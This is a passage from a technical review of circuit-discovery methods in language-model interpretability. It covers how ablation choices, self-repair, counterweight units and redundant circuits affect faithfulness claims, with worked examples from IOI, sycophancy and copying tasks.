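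### How the type of ablation changes the verdict

A sufficiency test also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
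- whether to destroy the signal on the original prompt or restore it on the contrasting one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same combination of choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular token positions. Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages tended to lower the score, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

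Ablating edges instead of heads matters because ablating heads leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, even those that the proposed circuit excludes. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges and token positions, so ablating the other edges at those positions is the closest test of their claim. In that test, the circuit overshot the full model, with a median score well over 100%.

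Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios for the same circuit and got substantially higher scores. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore score close to 100% on average and still behave quite differently from the model on some prompts.

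A small example suggests that no single type of ablation is correct. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the true algorithm in advance. One such program calculates the proportion of preceding tokens that are the letter "x". An edge in the resulting model carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation, because replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys the position information.

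Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the true circuit, but the search methods they tested replaced activations with those from other prompts, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same ablation as the search, and adapted two of the three methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

The type of ablation is part of the definition of the behaviour. In indirect object identification (IOI), setting activations outside the circuit to zero means the circuit must both work out that a name should come next and choose between the names. Replacing those activations with averages over similar sentences supplies the information that a name comes next, and so tests only the choice between the names.

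### Statistical tests on six published circuits

A faithfulness score has no built-in threshold for what counts as high enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced it with pass-or-fail tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier papers. Two are Tracr programs, the program that computes the proportion of "x" tokens and one that reverses a sequence. Two are circuits in GPT-2 Small, one for IOI and one for completing a later year ("greater-than"). The last two are from very small transformers. One completes variable names in Python documentation, and the other performs induction, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

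There are three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. A circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it scores higher is reliably more than 0.1 away from one half.
- **Independence.** After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
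- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much removing an added edge changes the score. They count an original edge as unnecessary if its removal does not reliably matter more than that of 90% of the added edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
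| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit because the test does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss violations.

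The minimality failures are more informative. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit and keep roughly the same faithfulness.

The circuits did much better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two discovered circuits outperformed random ones with 30% of the edges. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating the same number of randomly chosen edges outside it.

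One result casts doubt on removal as a measure of a circuit's quality. For IOI and greater-than, when the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This anomaly disappeared when activations were set to zero instead. Some of the parts left intact may push against the right answer, with nothing to oppose them once the circuit is gone.

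### Sycophancy in a larger model

These circuits perform narrow tasks in small models. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied a much broader behaviour, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each question with an instruction to answer sycophantically and, separately, with an instruction to answer normally. Another language model scored the answers for sycophancy. The average score was about 80 with the sycophantic instruction and 23 with the normal one.

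They ranked edges by EAP-IG and reported each circuit's faithfulness together with a matching measure of necessity,

$$N(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M \setminus C)$ is the output measure after ablating only the circuit. "Ablating" here means substituting activations from the run with the normal instruction.

| Edges in the set | Faithfulness | Necessity | Score, full model | Score, only these edges intact | Score, these edges ablated |
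|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | not reported | 80.19 | not reported | 45.87 |
| 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% | 81.95 | 27.38 | 20.35 |
| 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% | 80.53 | 75.07 | 20.46 |

The faithfulness figure for the 50 edges uses a different measure from the other two. The researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations at layer 20 that separates sycophantic from normal responses. The 50 edges reproduced 8.7% of the difference between the two instructions along that direction. Ablating a random set of 50 edges lowered the sycophancy score only to 72.02, so the selected edges clearly matter. But they reproduce little of the difference and do not form complete paths from the prompt. A researcher who ran only the removal test could easily mistake them for the mechanism.

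The two larger graphs are scored by how strongly the model prefers a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. The graph of 9,776 edges is necessary for the sycophancy but not sufficient. Ablating it eliminates the sycophancy, but keeping only that graph leaves the score close to its value under the normal instruction. The graph of 99,979 edges is also sufficient when judged by the generated answers, which retain about 90% of the gap between the two instructions. On the preference measure, it falls short of the 85% that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu require to call a circuit faithful.

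This is some evidence that sycophancy depends on a very broad computation, but the edge count is better read as an upper limit on how many edges are needed. EAP-IG has done badly at finding sparse circuits in other models, and a better ranking of edges might give a much smaller circuit. The largest graph also lacks a comparison with random edges, and ablating any 100,000 edges might disrupt sycophancy.

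The study also found a compact circuit for a different effect, the drop in sycophancy when the model is steered by changing its activations along the layer-20 direction. Steering lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Letting the change act through only 2,998 edges gave 39.4, and blocking those edges returned the score to 80.0, so the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the effect of steering.

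A single direction in the layer-20 activations explains only part of the sycophancy that the instruction produces. Resetting the activations along this direction to their values under the normal instruction removed 29.7% of the shift in preference. Replacing everything except this direction removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. A graph of 200,000 edges reproduced, with 82.9% faithfulness, the difference that the two instructions produce along this direction. Finding a small circuit that transmits an intervention is therefore poor evidence that a small circuit normally produces the behaviour.

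### Self-repair

A necessity test is easiest to interpret when removing a part leaves the rest of the model working as before. Often the rest changes, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much such changes can hide the effect of an ablation. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the average logit difference on their prompts only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

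A model's output can partly recover after one of its components is ablated, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how models recall facts and found that when they ablated an entire attention layer, another compensated. The models had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely token. If such a layer reduces it less after an ablation, the output partly recovers without any other part taking over the ablated layer's work.

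Ablating a single part understates its role when other parts compensate for the loss. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and other parts add 1.5 more once it is gone. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. The parts that compensate can also score close to zero, because removing them changes little while the original head still works. Sufficiency tests do not reveal that a circuit is missing these backups, because the original heads remain active throughout.

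### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong and colleagues propose a method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), that looks for parts whose importance grows after an ablation. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set $S$ of heads that support the behaviour. For IOI, $S$ is the three Name Mover Heads.
2. Run the model intact and record its logits, $z_0$. Run it again with $S$ ablated and record $z_S$.
3. For every other head $u$, ablate $u$ alone to get $z_u$, then ablate $u$ together with $S$ to get $z_{S \cup u}$.
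4. Calculate the effect of ablating $u$ in both conditions, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$ and $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$.
5. Reduce each set of logit changes to a magnitude $\mathcal{E}$. This is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it, averaged over the prompts.
6. Rank the heads by $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$.

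In the OR gate, let $S$ be part A. Ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating B after A destroys the behaviour, so B gets a high score. Ablating an irrelevant part has no effect in either condition, so it scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that scores calculated one component at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a part like B from an irrelevant one. The subtraction in the last step excludes heads that were just as important before $S$ was ablated.

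On IOI, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best score based only on the intact model, and 76% for ranking by the effect after removing $S$, without the subtraction. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal had similar effects on the output, the method's figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the method detects heads that respond specifically to losing the Name Movers, rather than to any damage.

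The selected heads also contribute to the recovery. After ablating the Name Movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model to stop them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead and an average of 0.27 for random sets of heads.

Other results are less decisive. An incomplete circuit's response to losing the Name Movers differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the selected heads reduced this gap to 0.24, but adding the heads chosen by the ranking without the subtraction reduced it to 0.18. The researchers also ablated the Name Movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups. The two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, only somewhat better than the 1.24 for random heads, although the full output distributions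 were much closer.

Outside the documented IOI backup heads, the method's scores correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-ranked induction heads in only five. The evidence for the method is therefore strong for the IOI circuit and fairly weak elsewhere.

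If this account is right, a mechanism can be spread across parts that have almost no measurable effect until others fail. Attribution scores from the intact model can miss these parts, so a circuit with a high share of the total attribution could still be incomplete. To list these backup parts, a researcher has to specify which failure they compensate for.

### Counterweights in place of backups

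Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for an ablated part respond to it all the time, and are not backups that ablation switches on. Many of these parts, which they call counterweights, oppose it in the intact model. When a researcher weakens the original signal, the counterweights oppose it less, and the output partly recovers.

Ahmad and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

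A normal ablation compares only two states, with the part and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the core's activation in steps. Let $a$ be its value on a statement, $a'$ its value on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint. They set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the core works normally, at 0 it does not distinguish the two statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

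A conventional ablation applies a dose that the researcher has not chosen. If the activation is 6 on a statement and 2 on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2. That dose signals the opposite verdict more strongly than the partner statement does, so the ablation goes well beyond removing the information.

At each dose, they replaced the activation of a later unit $r$ with the value it has on the partner statement, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right verdict. This reduction is the unit's contribution, $E_r$. They found that it approximately follows an affine law, a straight line with an intercept and a slope:

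$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$, fit separately for true and false statements, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

For one Gemma neuron on true statements, the intercept is −0.33 and the slope is −0.73. Its contribution is therefore −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core signals the opposite verdict. An experiment that compared only the intact and opposite-verdict states would seem to show the neuron compensating for the change in the core.

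Of the 81 later units tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes significantly different from zero. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the unit's input weights, at between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, though this match correlated about as well with the unit's effect in the intact model.

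The lines explained 65–91% of the variance in contributions at two intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. Smooth curves predicted those contributions even better. The experiment therefore supports a gradual response over a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear.

The law covers only one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single token, and only doses between −1 and 1. Beyond that range the response levels off and is no longer linear. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the models in general.

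They also tested the law on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using two of the Name Mover Heads as the core. Seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were documented backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

A head with a negative slope does not necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. For example, a head with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.2 at $\lambda = -1$. Gong and colleagues would call such a head a dormant backup. The eight backup heads in their experiment even made a positive direct contribution before any ablation. The counterweight account is quite convincing for units like the Gemma neuron, but it has not been shown to apply to the IOI backups.

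If the compensating parts are counterweights that oppose the answer, the intact mechanism already includes both parts that promote the answer and parts that oppose it, so a circuit made up only of helpful parts omits some of the mechanism. The behaviour can then survive an ablation without having a second route. Ablating a later part in the intact model can help show whether it is a counterweight or a dormant backup, since removing a counterweight should strengthen the behaviour, while removing a dormant backup should change almost nothing.

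### How repair divides into channels

Both kinds of response may contribute to the same recovery. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured them separately on IOI prompts. They ablated retrieval heads, which find the right name in the prompt and raise its logit much as Name Movers do, and accounted for the resulting change in the logit difference as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

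Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads made before ablation, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. The other terms measure repair, and a negative value in any of them adds to the loss. $R$ is the gain from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, but do so less when the signal weakens. $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream.

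When researchers ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the remainder. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as weaker copy suppression.

The proportions vary greatly between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, which have different sizes but the same training data, after ablations that removed similar contributions. These are the results for three of them, in logits:

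| Model size | Removed ($D$) | Copy suppression ($R$) | Other components ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Loss at output ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair comes from copy suppression, which fits the counterweight account. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it comes almost entirely from other components. In the largest model, 68% of the removed contribution appears as a loss at the output. A single ablation would badly misjudge the retrieval heads' contribution in the two smaller models but estimate it much more accurately in the largest, so researchers can't apply one correction for self-repair to all models.

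In a further experiment, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, instead of ablating the retrieval heads everywhere. Of the compensating heads, the copy-suppression heads still pushed less against the answer, as expected if they read the retrieval signal directly. The backup heads showed almost no increase, although they had responded to the full ablation. This is evidence against a direct connection from the ablated heads causing the backup heads' response, but they could still be responding to the same loss through intermediate parts.

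The largest model still seems to have backups, even though its net repair is weak. Holding 34 responding heads at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads outside the copy-suppression group was only 0.07. The responses may partly cancel because some heads compensate while others make the loss worse, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response. The backup thus seems to be spread across many more heads in the largest model, at least on these templated prompts, and a small net repair can hide it.

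## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Self-repair can preserve a behaviour after a researcher removes part of a circuit. Even in the intact model, many sets of parts may each be enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit search returns only one of these sets, and a second search may return another that shares few edges with the first.

### Why many circuits can pass the same test

Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least 3. Any three edges are enough, so there are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ minimal circuits. None of them is necessary, because the model still answers correctly with the other seven edges and fails only if at least eight are removed. All ten edges also have the same true attribution, so tiny errors in the scores determine which three rank highest.

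The number of circuits that qualify depends on the criterion. If a circuit must reproduce the full total of 10, only the set of all ten edges qualifies. Opposing edges make more than one circuit possible again. For example, if an eleventh edge subtracts 1, a circuit can omit that edge and any one of the others without changing the total.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, give a general version of this argument. It resembles the subset-sum problem, in which one looks for numbers in a list that add up to a target:

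1. For each edge $e$, list how much keeping it changes each output number on each prompt. With $N$ prompts and $m$ output numbers per prompt, this gives a vector $v_e$ with $D = Nm$ entries.
2. Assume local linearity: the effects of edges add up, so the effect of a circuit $C$ is close to $\sum_{e \in C} v_e$.
3. Divide the range of each entry into intervals of width $\delta$. If no edge changes any entry by more than $B$, the sums for circuits of $k$ edges fall into at most $K = (\lceil 2kB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ cells.
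4. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{k}$ circuits of size $k$. If this number exceeds $K$, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, and their effects differ by at most $\delta$ on every entry. A stricter condition of the same kind guarantees a pair with little overlap.
5. Assume a decision margin: on every prompt, the full model's top token leads all others by at least $\gamma$ logits. A circuit whose logits all stay within less than $\gamma/2$ of the full model's then gives the same answers.

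This makes it plausible that a large model contains many adequate circuits, but it doesn't prove that any real model does. The counting step shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits also stay close to the full model. Local linearity is also a strong assumption, because their circuits keep only about 3% of the edges. An approximation that holds for small changes may fail when the other 97% are removed.

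The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head and each MLP block as one edge, so GPT-2 Small has 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. Because $K$ is at least $2^D$, the condition fails once there are 156 prompts, even with a single output number per prompt. The finer graphs that researchers use in experiments contain far more circuits, but $D$ still grows with every extra prompt and output number.

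In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with small multilayer perceptrons they trained to compute Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, they could locate it in several places in the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

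This is very strong evidence that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. It is weaker evidence about language models, because these networks had no attention heads and learned only simple functions.

### Two circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits in GPT-2 Small directly. Their search method gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$, a value between 0 and 1, represents how likely the search is to keep the edge. Training adjusts these numbers to achieve three aims: the circuit should perform the task with all other edges set to zero, it should be small, and the rest of the model should fail without it. Once the search has found a set of edges $R$, the next search includes a penalty for reusing them,

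$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph.

On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, overlaps ranged from 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies from 91% to 100%.

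The circuits' overlap of 4.1% is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The penalty accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. Without it, two searches from different random starting points gave an overlap of 18.5%, about twelve times the chance level.

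The circuits look more alike when compared by nodes. Their node overlap is 64.2%, but each circuit uses about 70% of all nodes, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times. With the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one IOI circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core.

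But a strict intersection is a poor way to find a core, because a single search that misses an edge excludes it. An edge that each search has an 80% chance of selecting has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, so 11 is far more than chance would produce. The intersection also stopped shrinking after the sixteenth search. These 11 edges achieve over 90% accuracy on their own, which makes them a fairly good candidate for a core.

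### The three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still performs the task, and found three edges that give 86.7% accuracy with everything else set to zero. These edges form a single chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting layers and heads from zero), and from that head to the output.

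Such a small circuit probably doesn't work the way the full model does. The head receives nothing on its query and key inputs, so its attention can't depend on the tokens and spreads evenly over them. Wang and colleagues had found that this head is one of two that lower the right answer's score in the full model. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, evenly spread attention will lower the repeated name's score more, because that name occurs twice. The circuit could then choose the right name without the steps the Name Mover Heads use to find and copy it. High accuracy with all other edges set to zero is therefore weak evidence that a circuit performs the same computation as the model.

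Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. In the full model, removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the additional damage from removing a second must come from other paths that use these edges.

Other results suggest that the three edges have a special role. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut average IOI accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded the edges from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

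When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second, they did find sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. But a circuit that only has to handle prompts with the right name first could succeed by always choosing the first name. These results therefore don't show that the full task has a good circuit without the three edges.

### How the search affects what the circuits share

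Chen and colleagues tried three other search methods on IOI: EAP, ACDC and Edge Pruning. They varied the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. They repeated it with different random numbers. The table compares ACDC and Edge Pruning with their main method.

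| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges common to all runs | Common edges as a share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' main method, with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues' main method, no penalty | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning, full-output loss | 499 | 226 | 45% |
| ACDC, other edges set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
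| ACDC, values from a contrasting prompt | 353 | 174 | 49% |

The number of runs affects how many edges survive in every run, so the safest comparisons are between the two versions of each method. The two versions of Edge Pruning differ only in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The task loss rewards the right answer, while the full-output loss rewards matching the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Switching to the full-output loss raised the lowest overlap between any two runs from 0.064 to 0.340. On the task of completing Python documentation, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

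Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full output makes the search keep edges that have little to do with the task, which makes the method look more stable than it is. Another possible explanation, from the toy case, is that a stricter criterion leaves less choice, because many sets of edges can reach a total of 3 but far fewer reproduce the full total. Both explanations fit the results. The right criterion depends on the claim, and a researcher who wants to explain only the choice between two names has to accept that many circuits will work. The low overlap is fairly weak evidence that the model itself has many equally important mechanisms.

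Changing the prompts can also change the resulting circuit, even when the method and criterion stay the same. When Chen and colleagues ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names, they found different circuits, although these performed rather poorly at the task.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of this variation to the scoring. EAP-IG's average gives the gradient at every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if most of the activation's change happens in one step. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step. For an activation $a$ and $K$ steps, the score is

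$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

where $M$ is the output measure, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that point.

Suppose the activation takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 over four steps, and the output rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. The true change in the output is 1. The gradient is 1 at the first step and 0 at the other three. Averaging the four gradients gives 0.25, and multiplying by the activation's total change of 2 gives a score of 0.5. CEAP counts only the first step's change of 1 and gives the correct score.

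Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same larger set and compared the resulting circuits. They tested three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, treating each sentence template separately because different templates gave different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from imprecise scores rather than from the model.

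### Circuits that differ but transfer

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether structurally different circuits also work differently. It uses a copying task in which the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the original five again, and should continue with the target. The words are random, so their meaning doesn't help the model predict the target.

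The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. For a control condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The table shows the average overlap between two circuits from the same condition and between two from different conditions. The last two columns give the average accuracy of whole circuits.

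| Model size | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Changing the word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects, but repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band changes the selection much more. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges from three searches on the same condition appeared in all three circuits. The circuits still worked almost as well on one another's prompts as on their own.

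The averages obscure a large difference in the largest model, where circuits from the two less frequent bands scored 92.1% on more frequent words, while circuits from more frequent bands scored 71.7% on less frequent words. The paper's explanation is that the circuits for less frequent words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The pattern did not hold in a second task, subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for less frequent words were not consistently larger.

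To look for a core shared across circuits, the researchers grouped edges by how many of the five conditions selected them. Edges selected in all five recovered only 13.7–71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. When edges selected in three or four conditions were added, the larger set recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. It also recovered nearly all of the accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

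The edges outside the strict core also seemed to help in all conditions. In the largest model, adding the edges labelled as specific to one condition raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that condition and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

However, these figures are hard to interpret. In every model, adding the edges closes the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit on the edges' own condition, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute very little. The added set may therefore have included edges that other conditions also selected, which would make transfer easier. The whole-circuit accuracies in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on how the edges were grouped.

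### What each part of the test can detect

These results depend on testing exactly the edges in the circuit, which the paper calls edge-level evaluation. Many studies use a looser method, source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a part's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head has edges to 50 later parts and the circuit includes only one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

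In the largest model, the strict core had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A source-level test would have suggested that the edges common to all five conditions were nearly the whole mechanism.

The researchers also ran interchange tests on the full models. They took the residual stream at the final token of one prompt and substituted it into the same position while the model processed another prompt. If the model then gave the first prompt's answer, the substitution had transferred the information needed to produce it. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time when the two prompts came from different bands, and the rate differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points when they came from the same band.

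These figures come from the layer where the substitution worked best, which was late in every model (layer 21 of 24 in the largest). By then the residual stream may already contain most of the answer. The interchange tests are good evidence that late layers represent the answer in the same format for common and rare words, but they provide much less evidence about whether earlier layers compute it in the same way.

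The researchers used a positive control to check whether the method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Direct ablations confirmed that in six models, copying relied on attention heads and lookup relied on MLP blocks.

In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule but only 57.7% accurate on the other. The method can therefore detect clearly separate mechanisms, but this was an easy case because the two rules used different kinds of component and required different answers. If two mechanisms gave the same answers, each circuit could score perfectly on the other's prompts, and the transfer test would miss the difference.

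The test could also miss a small advantage on a circuit's own condition. Depending on the model, the advantage must be at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers did find advantages of 1.6–2.9 points in all five models. These disappeared when the removed edges were set to zero, and the researchers suggest that the ablation method had caused them. But the three largest models had almost no accuracy left in that test, so it could hardly have revealed an advantage. The circuits may still specialise slightly by word frequency. They may also differ in finer ways, because the search keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together.

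### Many mechanisms or many descriptions

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once, rather than some being backups that respond to ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with their paper, argues that a single computation can have many adequate circuits. There is strong evidence that many circuits can pass the same test, but it is less clear what this shows about the model.

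Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the two IOI circuits are not fully independent. If they were, removing one should leave the other working. When the researchers removed the circuit with 1,158 edges, the remaining model still contained 93% of the other circuit, yet its accuracy fell to 46.2%. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the other remaining edges interfere. The search looks for circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may tend to select edges that several routes depend on. The circuits seem more like overlapping parts of one redundant computation than separate mechanisms.

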